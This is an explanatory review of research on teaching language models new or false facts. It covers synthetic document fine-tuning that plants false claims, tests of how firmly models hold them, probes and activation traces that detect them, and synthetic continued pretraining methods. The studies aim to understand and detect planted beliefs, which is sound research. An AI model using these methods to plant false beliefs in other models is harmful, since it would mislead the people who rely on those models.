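The debates show that synthetic document fine-tuning plants claims more firmly than prompting does. They can't show whether models hold those claims as firmly as pretrained facts, because the opponent argued only against planted claims. A model might also give up a pretrained fact, such as the Space Needle's location, after four turns of argument.

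Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes much closer to a direct comparison. They placed a fine-tuned model in a simulated task where a web search returned a detailed account of the truth, and its agreement with the planted claim fell substantially. They then gave the original model a search result containing the false account, and it often gave answers that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. For most kinds of claim, the two models changed their answers at comparable rates.

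These two tests are the best available evidence on how the two kinds of fact compare under challenge. They covered the same subjects and presented the evidence in the same way, and neither suggests that fine-tuned facts are generally weaker. The test may even have been harder for the planted claims. The fine-tuned model had usually learned the truth in pretraining, so the search result could bring back an old answer, as prompts did in the experiments on reversion after editing. The original model had presumably never seen the invented account.

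However, a detailed web page may be persuasive enough to change a model's answer whether it holds the fact weakly or firmly. Slocum and colleagues found that simulated web pages changed answers more than users' statements did, and that system prompts changed them least. Weaker evidence might therefore reveal a difference in how firmly the facts are held. The comparison is also of little use for claims about events after the training cutoff, because the original model had no pretrained answer to change.

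### Do planted claims look like knowledge inside the model?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on general knowledge to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They then counted how often the probes classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. The probes often did this after both prompting and synthetic document fine-tuning, except with egregious claims.

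But the prompted models abandoned many of the same claims when challenged. An ordinary probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it robustly.

For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods that synthetic document fine-tuning had planted. It failed to identify any of the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about earlier events.

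The probe classified the planted true facts accurately, so learning a fact late from synthetic documents was not enough to make it look false. When the researchers left these facts out of the probe's training, the probe could also use signs of synthetic training, and it caught more of the claims about earlier events. Even then, it missed all the claims set after the cutoff.

A difference in internal activity doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fine-tuned facts, because the probe may have relied partly on traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did.

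Slocum and colleagues call synthetic document fine-tuning a partial success, which seems fair for false claims, given how much the results depended on plausibility. Their best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted success less well. This fits the earlier argument about margins, because a false answer that starts closer to the true one needs a smaller shift to overtake it.

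### Clear documents matter more than believable ones

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that contained vague statements, inconsistencies and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent with the invented account, or more direct in stating it, improved the results substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

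Fine-tuning instilled the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

Labelling the documents as false made the model less likely to accept egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims, even though the model easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In another version, they also listed the untrue parts.

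The training objective may explain this, because a model trained on a document about cakes has to predict "450°F" whether or not a notice at the top calls the document false. The notice can influence that prediction, but the weight changes that make "450°F" more likely may also affect the model's answers when no notice is present.

An instruction to pretend that a false account was true did keep a model from adopting the false claims in its training conversations. Slocum and colleagues put the instruction at the start of the conversations and removed it for testing. The model then didn't give the planted claims as its own answers. The researchers suggest that it had learned them as part of a role. A similar instruction in ordinary documents weakened the effect of training on the claims but didn't eliminate it.

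#### Why ready uptake is not evidence of durability

When a model adopts a claim despite a warning label, this shows only how easily training can change its answer. Whether the claim lasts depends on what happens when the weights change again. In its main challenges, *Believe It or Not* changed only the prompt and did not first train the models on other material.

In other experiments, the facts that O'Neill and colleagues taught by repetition worked well at first but faded during later training. The same happened to many of Wen and Zhang's ROME edits.

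Planted facts may even be weakly entrenched because models learn them so readily. If labels and source credibility hardly affect what a model learns, later documents could replace the planted claim just as easily. The false capitals in *Misinformation Without Triggers* were well retained but poorly entrenched, since they survived unrelated training but not training on the true statements.

### Claims supplied in the prompt

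Synthetic document fine-tuning usually requires a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in the tag at the start, and then tested it with new claims.

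The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, with 25 separately fine-tuned models for comparison, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. An answer counted as belief only if the model used the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

On simple questions about new claims, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model came close to the separately fine-tuned models on questions that required it to work out a consequence or estimate a quantity, except on events after the training cutoff. It did less well on practical tasks because it cited the prompt more often.

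The prompt-conditioned model also held up less well under challenge. In one test, the researchers asked about a claim, told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, and then said that authoritative references clearly stated the opposite. The separately fine-tuned models kept giving the claim more often than the prompt-conditioned model did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the prompt-conditioned model for using claims without citing the tag reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it.

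The scores in this comparison depend on how often a model asserts the claim in the first place, as well as how often it yields. Sutradhar and Roger counted a success only if the model asserted the claim at the start and still asserted it after both rebuttals. If one model asserts claims in 90 of 100 conversations and keeps them in 72, while another asserts them in 60 and keeps them in 48, they score 72% and 48%, even though each kept 80% of the claims it had asserted.

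The separately fine-tuned models had also trained on thousands of documents about the claim being tested, while the prompt-conditioned model saw the claim only in its prompt. The results therefore suggest that training a model on a claim makes the claim more robust than supplying it in a prompt does, even when the model has been trained to accept such prompts. They don't show how robust either kind of claim is compared with a true fact from pretraining, because the researchers didn't challenge true facts with the same rebuttals.

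The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced in the model's internal activity while it answered. The signal was no stronger for tagged claims than when a model recalled true facts. The model could still abandon tagged claims when challenged, so an absence of internal signs of falsehood doesn't guarantee robustness.

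Sutradhar and Roger also found that synthetic document fine-tuning on a single claim made models much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river, although their scores on three standard capability tests hardly changed. If training makes a model more likely to treat fictional things as real, some of its resistance to correction may come from that general change. The prompt-conditioned model largely avoided this problem. Slocum and colleagues didn't run the same test, so it is unclear whether the problem affected their larger model.

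### True new facts

The claims set after the training cutoff are the closest available substitutes for true new facts. They contradicted nothing in the training data, held up well when challenged, and resembled knowledge even on the stricter probe. One might expect true new facts to do at least as well.

But the false versions of recent events had an advantage, because the original model found them plausible even before training. Slocum and colleagues started from newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. These tended to be surprising, and in the planted versions they often didn't happen. The original model gave many answers consistent with the false versions, although it declined to answer about half of the open questions. A model could find the true event harder to accept than the false alternative, since it can't independently check which happened.

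The 20 true facts in the stricter probe experiment are more direct evidence, but the researchers used them only as controls. They didn't report whether models stuck to those facts in debates or when a search result contradicted them. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether models could remember and use invented facts that didn't contradict anything familiar, but not whether the models would stick to them when challenged.

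A fair test could use real events that one model learned in pretraining and a similar model with an earlier cutoff learned through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Researchers would choose events to which both models initially gave similar probabilities, then challenge both with the same arguments and false search results. They should count how often each model abandons an answer it gave at the start, so that a model that never learned a fact isn't counted as having abandoned it.

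## Are fine-tuned facts stored in a different place?

Nobody has shown that fine-tuning stores facts in different layers from pretraining. A fine-tuned fact could be less usable because it is in different layers, because the model doesn't pass it to the computation that needs it, or because it is stored in the same place but less strongly. The best causal evidence supports the second explanation, but it comes only from fine-tuned facts. The causal evidence on layers also leaves out pretrained facts, since it compares two kinds of fine-tuned fact. Experiments have shown that more exposure makes a fact stronger, without testing where the model stores it.

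### How a model recalls a pretrained fact

In the usual account, a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" in two steps. First, MLP (feed-forward) modules in the middle layers add information about the Space Needle to the vector for the last token of its name. Attention modules in later layers then copy that information to the prompt's final token, where the model predicts "Seattle".

This account comes largely from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed before they built ROME. They ran GPT-2 XL on each prompt three times. In the first run, they saved every internal vector. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name at the input, so the model often failed to give the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If this makes the right answer more probable again, that vector carries information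 the model uses.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP modules accounted for most of the effect at that token. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

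Meng and colleagues also restored vectors while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those layers seem to work through the MLP modules above them. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a similar effect.

### Why a successful edit doesn't confirm the location

Causal tracing follows activations, the vectors a model computes while it reads a prompt, so it doesn't directly show which weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore used ROME as a test. They reasoned that if a middle MLP module stores facts, changing its weights should change a fact.

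ROME did change facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that successful edits at the traced location are an incomplete check on tracing. They don't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit. For example, if tracing identifies layer 15 but edits succeed 95% of the time in both layer 15 and layer 5, tracing hasn't helped in choosing a layer.

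This can easily happen because every layer adds to the same running vector. A strong enough signal for "Paris" could enter at many points and still reach the final token. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Holmov and colleagues later found that the original answer usually remains recoverable after a ROME edit, which also suggests that an edit can work without replacing the stored fact.

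The layers that change most during fine-tuning aren't necessarily the ones that store the new fact, and a method that succeeds in one layer doesn't rule out that other layers store it too.

### Which layers do new facts depend on?

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested this by undoing fine-tuning one layer at a time. They taught Llama 3 and Gemma models 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions.

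One set of texts stated each fact in ten different wordings, while the other only implied it. For example, a passage might give several cities a colour each, with green for Copperton, and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. The other cities appear alongside Andoria just as often, so the model can't learn the answer just from which names occur together.

After training on the plain statements, the models answered direct questions perfectly, but they gave the right city almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that the models had mostly learned which words appear together (co-occurrence) and little of the factual association that reasoning requires. Models trained on the implied facts gave the right city clearly different probabilities after the two sentences.

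The researchers then reset the fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values, starting from the first layer or the last, and watched when accuracy fell. After fine-tuning on plain statements, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, whereas after fine-tuning on the indirect texts it depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third after fine-tuning on either kind of text.

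This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed the weights and measured the result. But another of their experiments shows that co-occurrence doesn't have to go in the middle layers. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statements, all layers | 100% | 58% | 39% |
| Plain statements, lowest third only | 100% | 51% | 41% |
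| Plain statements, upper two-thirds reset, then trained again | 100% | 71% | 51% |
| Indirect texts, all layers | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When only the lowest third of the layers was trained, the model still learned to answer direct questions without getting better at reasoning. Zhang, Li and Wu suggest that it simply learned co-occurrence in those layers. Resetting the upper layers and training again did help, probably because the reset made the model's predictions worse and so left it more to learn. The training text mattered much more than either treatment.

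The names of the layers can also mislead. Meng and colleagues found their strongest effect at the subject in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, which they call a middle layer. It is only 31% of the way up the model, so it would fall within Zhang, Li and Wu's lowest third. A well-taught new fact may end up roughly where tracing finds pretrained facts, and it may be that only a poorly taught one depends on higher layers. However, the two studies used different models and methods, and neither applied its method to both pretrained and fine-tuned facts.

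### Can the model use what it has stored?

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that a fine-tuned model can hold a fact in a form it fails to use. The researchers trained six Qwen and Llama models on question-answer pairs from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models correctly answered at most about 6% of a sample of these questions.

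Each pair taught one fact, such as which gene is active in the embryo or which drug targets that gene. The models then had to combine two facts, for instance to say which drug targets the gene active in the embryo. They recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

#### The self-patching test

Self-patching moves a model's own vectors between layers:

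1. The model reads a two-step question, and the researchers save the vectors at the tokens that name the starting entity ("embryo" in the example) at one layer.
2. The model reads the same question again, and the researchers insert the saved vectors at another layer.
3. The model finishes its computation, and the researchers check whether the answer is now correct.

They repeated this for every pair of layers. The inserted vectors come from the same model processing the same question, so they add no outside information. If moving them turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had useful information in a layer where it couldn't use it.

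Dai and colleagues compared self-patching with two alternatives, inserting vectors from an unrelated fact and asking the model to write out its reasoning. These are the accuracies on two-step biomedical questions:

| Model | No help | Unrelated vectors | Written reasoning | Self-patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 15% | 13% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11% | 18% | 29% | 54% |
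| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 19% | 39% | 50% |

Across all six models and both databases, self-patching multiplied two-step accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. These figures are an upper bound because the researchers needed the right answers to identify the layers that worked best. Patching in unrelated vectors also helped a little, so part of the improvement may come from simply disturbing the computation, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

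Written reasoning worked better in larger models. In the largest Qwen model, it achieved about 70% of the improvement that self-patching did, without changing the model's vectors. A larger model can apparently work around much of the problem by stating the first answer and then using it as part of the prompt.

#### What the best layers reveal

The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and worked best when inserted in the middle layers. Extra computation might explain why late vectors helped, since moving them to the middle sends them through some layers a second time, but it can't explain why early vectors helped, because they skip layers when moved.

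Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in early or late layers, where the middle layers that do multi-step reasoning can't use them. The claim that the middle layers can't use these facts is better supported than the claim about where they are stored. A vector in a late layer contains what all the earlier layers have added to it, so a fact that is readable there may come from weights in much earlier layers. The self-patching results therefore don't contradict the findings of Zhang, Li and Wu, who located the changes in the weights.

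The researchers also repeated the test after each pass through the training data and illustrate the results with two facts. Before the model had learned a fact, no patch helped. Once it had, some patches worked, and more did with further training. The model eventually needed no patch for one fact, but it stopped improving on the other before reaching that point. Dai and colleagues attribute the stall to the training loss, which becomes too small to drive further changes once the model reliably gives the trained answer.

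If that is right, a training objective that keeps pushing the information towards the middle should help. They added this penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ × |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|²

Here h_mid is the starting entity's vector halfway up the model, h_late is its vector three-quarters of the way up, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pulls the middle vector towards the later one, which it treats as a constant. With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no patching at test time and no loss of recall. Applying the penalty between two late layers gave little or no improvement.

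Since this penalty changed what the models could do by themselves, it is better evidence of a routing problem than self-patching alone. A routing problem could also help explain why O'Neill and colleagues' model was so much better at combining two facts when both were in its prompt. But Dai and colleagues did not run the test on pretrained facts. Models may have the same difficulty combining those, in which case poor routing wouldn't explain a difference between the two kinds of fact.

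### How fine-tuning can hide facts the model already has

Fine-tuning can also make facts from pretraining harder for a model to recall. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) explains how this could happen even when all the fine-tuning answers are true and the model saw every fact in pretraining.

A question about someone's occupation contains a name and wording that is the same for everyone. A model can attend to the name and recall that person's occupation, or attend to the shared wording and guess a common occupation, such as actor. Ghosal and colleagues analysed these two strategies in a one-layer transformer. They define a fact's salience as how strongly the subject alone points to the correct answer.

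When the model trains on a question about a well-known person, the name predicts the answer better than the generic words in the question do, so training increases attention to the name. When the person is obscure, the generic words may predict the answer better, so training shifts attention to them. This shift affects the model's answers about everyone, because the same generic words appear in every question of that type.

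In their proof, the model gets a fact wrong when:

attention to the subject ≤ d / salience

where d is a constant. Suppose d is 1 and training has reduced attention to subjects to 0.3. A fact with a salience of 5 survives, because it needs attention above only 0.2. A fact with a salience of 2 needs more than 0.5, so the model gets it wrong. The weights that connect subjects with answers haven't changed, and the model could give both answers again if its attention recovered.

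The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on questions whose answer was always "the United States", "soccer" or "actor". They trained one version on questions about popular subjects and another on questions about obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the first version scored 44.5% and the second 37.4%. The two versions performed about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. The gap appeared on the less popular ones, as the theory predicts for facts with lower salience.

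The version trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name. But Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether restoring that attention would restore accuracy, so in the real model the two are only correlated. Reduced attention also can't be the only way fine-tuning does harm, because *How do language models learn facts?* found that attention stayed stable while fine-tuning damaged a small model's older knowledge.

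### Strength and form

In Ghosal and colleagues' theory, how strongly a fact is stored is connected to how it is routed, since a weakly stored fact needs more attention to survive. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a fact's salience grows at least in proportion to how often the model sees it in pretraining. The OLMo 2 rerun gives causal evidence that more copies of a document leave a stronger trace, but it can't show whether weak and strong facts are stored in the same weights.

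The form in which a model stores a fact may also matter. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied which pretrained facts a model can build on. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also choose it for Munich if it can use its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

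They predicted that this would work best when the original answers were linearly readable, meaning a simple probe could identify the continent from the model's vector for the place. Intuitively, if the vectors for European places all lie in one region, a small change that makes the model answer "crab" for Paris will tend to do the same for Munich. If the vectors are scattered, the model may have to learn each place separately.

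The prediction held in all eleven models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion weights. Across 70 relations, the correlation between linear readability before fine-tuning and accuracy on new subjects afterwards was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often its subjects appeared in a large pretraining corpus.

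Recall was a weaker predictor. Its correlation with accuracy on new subjects was 0.63 to 0.74, and this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 when they controlled for linear readability. The models' mistakes pointed the same way. When a model chose the wrong label, the label matched one of the probe's three most likely answers in 21.5% of cases, about two and a half times the rate after the researchers shuffled the errors. (They split the credit when several explanations fitted an error.)

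A model can therefore recall two relations equally well but differ in how well it can build on them. But Mehri and Schütze measured linear readability without changing it, so something else about the relations could explain the difference. They also measured it only for facts the models had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned facts might not be linearly readable even when the model recalls them well. That would explain some of their brittleness, but Mehri and Schütze didn't test it.

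### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models differ visibly from their originals, but a visible difference isn't necessarily a stored fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material. Researchers had used synthetic documents to plant false facts in 20 of them.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens and averaged the differences. The average still reflected the topic of the fine-tuning; for a model trained on false baking advice, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations during an ordinary conversation,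 the model began producing text like its training documents.

An AI agent that had this information and could ask each pair of models five questions identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the information did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions.

To find out what the trace does, Minder and colleagues removed it by replacing that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. So the trace affects the model's predictions, probably by making text about baking, or whatever the documents had in common, more likely. They suspect that this is overfitting to a collection with a single subject.

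Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it substantially. With 80,000 ordinary texts, adding the difference to the activations barely changed the subject of the output.

With the mixture, a small Llama model also adopted the false facts less strongly. This effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, which could keep much of what they had learned about the claim while losing most of the trace. This suggests that the trace mainly reflects the topic and isn't where the model stores the fact.

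The trace also seems to come from training on a narrow subject, not just from training after pretraining. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. Their agents also could no longer reliably identify the subject when the training data was an equal mix of synthetic documents and web pages, the mix Slocum and colleagues used.

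### Does a model record when it learned something?

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a more specific trace of training order. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so the model couldn't recognize anyone from pretraining. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on each group in turn.

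The researchers then asked the model about each invented name and averaged its internal vectors within each of the six groups. The averages lay along a line in the order the model had trained on the groups. A probe could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on.

Some of the results fit the obvious explanation, that facts are stronger when the model has learned them more recently. Names the model had never seen lay at one end of the line, and the most recently learned names lay at the other. Training on an old group again moved it to the recent end, and training on a group for three times as long moved it further that way.

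But strength doesn't seem to explain everything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the groups on measures of the model's confidence and the size of its activations, and the probes still worked at most positions in the prompt. They also trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, so that every group was seen equally recently. The probe could still tell the first group from the last with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

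Because the researchers chose the order of training, the experiment shows that order affects the model's activations. It doesn't show that differences in activations make older or newer facts more durable. When the researchers trained a model specifically to say which of two training stages a name came from, it was right for 79.8% of new names, so a model can learn to use information about training order. They don't claim that it uses this information when answering ordinary questions.

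All six stages were fine-tuning stages, and the researchers didn't compare fine-tuned facts with pretrained ones. The line pointed in nearly the same direction in separate runs with different data, so they suspected that the pretrained model already had this direction. They left open whether it could be used to recover the order in which a model learned its pretraining data.

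## Can continued pretraining on synthetic text make new facts as durable as old ones?

Continued pretraining on synthetic text can teach a model many facts from a small set of documents. The main experiments show how much generated text a model needs to learn a document, but they tested the model at the end of continued pretraining, so it is unclear how long the facts last.

### Why a small corpus teaches so little

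A company's internal documents or an obscure book may state a fact only once, while a well-known fact appears in pretraining data in many different wordings. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) compares linear algebra, which appears in textbooks, lecture notes, online discussions and Python programs, with a new area of mathematics that might have only a few textbooks.

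More training on the few available documents doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the raw text of 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and the model then answered questions about them less accurately than before. The texts had about 1.3 million tokens in total, while the smallest corpus the researchers list from earlier work on continued pretraining had 14.9 billion. They suggest that the narrow material harmed the model's general command of English and that each fact appeared in too few forms. The second explanation fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can memorize a text almost perfectly and still fail questions about it.

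### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, uses a second language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to expand the corpus. GPT-4 Turbo first lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts, then writes a text about how each pair and each triple of entities relate in that document. Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times as many as in the source, and trained Llama 3 8B on them for two passes, with replay of general web text.

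The test had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each question named the article and its author, but the model couldn't see the article. Continued pretraining raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the articles, so the trained model can't have learned only what GPT-4 already knew. But GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the relevant article in its prompt, so the trained model still missed many questions that the articles could answer.

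Searching the articles and putting the best passages in the prompt raised the original Llama model to 60.4%. EntiGraph therefore achieved about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, without using any documents at test time. Combining the two gave 62.6%.

Yang and colleagues trained separate models on random samples of the synthetic text, varying the sample size. Each doubling of the number of tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount. Plain rephrasing with three fixed prompts improved accuracy more slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating rephrased text at 38 million tokens.

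#### How many contexts ten entities can yield

Suppose a document about Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts in the cold, names ten entities, including the metal and liquid nitrogen. The number of combinations is:

pairs: 10 × 9 / 2 = 45

triples: 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120

EntiGraph would therefore require 165 texts. Zorvathine belongs to 9 of the pairs and 36 of the triples, so 45 texts have to discuss it. One pair and eight triples contain both Zorvathine and liquid nitrogen, so the same statement about the two could appear in nine contexts, eight of which each include a different third entity.

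The number of texts grows quickly with the length of the entity list. Twenty entities yield 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, about eight times as many combinations as ten entities yield. With a rephrasing prompt, by contrast, the researcher requests the same content every time.

The 165 combinations are an upper limit on useful variety. Some triples may have no real connection in the document, and the generator might then pad the text or invent a link. The prompts also name entities rather than facts, so if −10 °C isn't on the list, none of the 45 texts about Zorvathine has to mention its melting point.

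#### The model of the scaling curve

EntiGraph adds no new information to the source, so Yang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model to explain why it helps. The model represents knowledge as a table with a row and a column for each of V entities. A cell contains 1 if the language model has learned how the row's entity relates to the column's, and 0 otherwise. The source documents set each cell to 1 with probability λ/V, so each entity starts with about λ learned relations.

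Each round of generation picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of known relations in the source that leads from the first to the second. If there is one, the language model learns a direct relation between the first entity and every other entity on the chain. For example, if the source relates Zorvathine to liquid nitrogen and, elsewhere, liquid nitrogen to hospital scanners, a generated text can relate Zorvathine directly to the scanners.

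After t rounds, the share of filled cells is approximately:

λ/V + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

C is the share of pairs that a chain connects. The sum runs over groups of those pairs, where μₖ is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one round fills a given pair in that group. Pairs on many chains fill quickly, while pairs at the far end of long chains fill slowly.

Suppose half the connected pairs have a 1% chance of being filled in each round and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The share filled is then:

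| Rounds | Share of connected pairs filled |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

Growth is nearly proportional to the number of rounds at first. Then each tenfold increase in rounds adds a similar amount, and finally the curve levels off. The real formula has the same three phases. The plateau, C, depends on the source, because generation can't connect entities that no chain of known relations links. In a very large table with three known relations per entity, C is about 88%.

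The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. That is only modest evidence for the mechanism, since a sum of many exponentials can fit most curves that rise and then slow down. The mathematical model also assumes that one mention is enough to learn a relation and that a learned relation is never forgotten, so it can't predict how long the facts will last.

### Active Reading

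EntiGraph treats every document the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model generate study strategies for each document. For a history article, it might propose a timeline, an analogy or a self-test. The model then applies each strategy separately to write training text. In a second version, the prompt also describes the type of test the model will face, and the model generates some possible questions before choosing its strategies.

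Lin and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks. SimpleWikiQA consists of 3,449 obscure questions that Wikipedia can answer, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. They generated about 4 billion words with each method, trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps and mixed in 10% pretraining data. The FinanceBench column covers only the questions that mainly require finding information:

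| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 4% |
| Source documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Question-answer pairs | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, told about the test | 66% | 61% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 66% | 85% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the original model did with the document in its prompt. But Wikipedia is part of the pretraining data of most language models, so many of these facts weren't new. Training may have strengthened facts that the model already held weakly. FinanceBench is probably a better test of new facts, and on it, putting the document in the prompt still gave much better results.

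The methods differed little in how many answers their texts contained. When Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions, most were answerable after about 75 generated passages, whichever method was used. Question-answer pairs covered the most answers but led to lower accuracy than Active Reading. The Active Reading texts were more varied, which may explain the higher accuracy, but the comparison doesn't separate variety from other differences.

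#### Why pretraining data mattered at scale

Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when Lin and colleagues used 16 times as many documents, still less than 2% of Wikipedia. In response, they raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and added much more pretraining data.

Every test run of this recipe included 5,000 steps on the target documents. Those steps made up 80% of the shortest run and 2.5% of the longest, which took 200,000 steps. The rest of the longest run was half pretraining data and half generated text about Wikipedia in general. Accuracy on the target questions was poor in runs of intermediate length but recovered in the longest runs, as did accuracy on Natural Questions, a broader test of Wikipedia knowledge.

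The models in the middle of the range gave sensible wrong answers. One named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an engineering award he had won in another year, so it had apparently learned his connection to the award but not the date. Lin and colleagues therefore doubt that general damage to the model fully explains the drop. They suggest pretraining data may either restore abilities the model needs for the test or make it more receptive to new knowledge, perhaps by reversing the fall in knowledge entropy that Kim and colleagues described.

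The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the runs with more of it were longer and included more of the other Wikipedia text. The longer runs also spread the same 5,000 target steps among far more steps on other text, much as pretraining scatters mentions of a fact, and that spacing could itself have helped.

In their largest run, Lin and colleagues generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles, added 1 trillion tokens of pretraining data and trained for four passes, or 8 trillion tokens in total. The resulting 8-billion-weight model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the larger set of obscure questions from which SimpleWikiQA comes. The original Llama model scored 7.3%, and the 405-billion-weight Llama model scored 17.1%. WikiExpert improved much less on more ordinary questions, from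 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA, and the largest models still scored well above it on both.

### SPA and the value of elaborate generation

Much simpler ways of generating text may work just as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same seven prompts for every document and repeated them until they had as much text as they needed. The prompts were for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

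They repeated the QuALITY experiment with Llama 3 8B, mostly using gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo:

| Method | Generator | 27 million tokens | 455 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPA | gpt-oss-120b | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Question-answer pairs | gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| Question-answer pairs | GPT-4 Turbo | 53.0% | not reported |
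| Active Reading | gpt-oss-120b | not reported | 51.8% |
| EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo | not reported | 56.2% |

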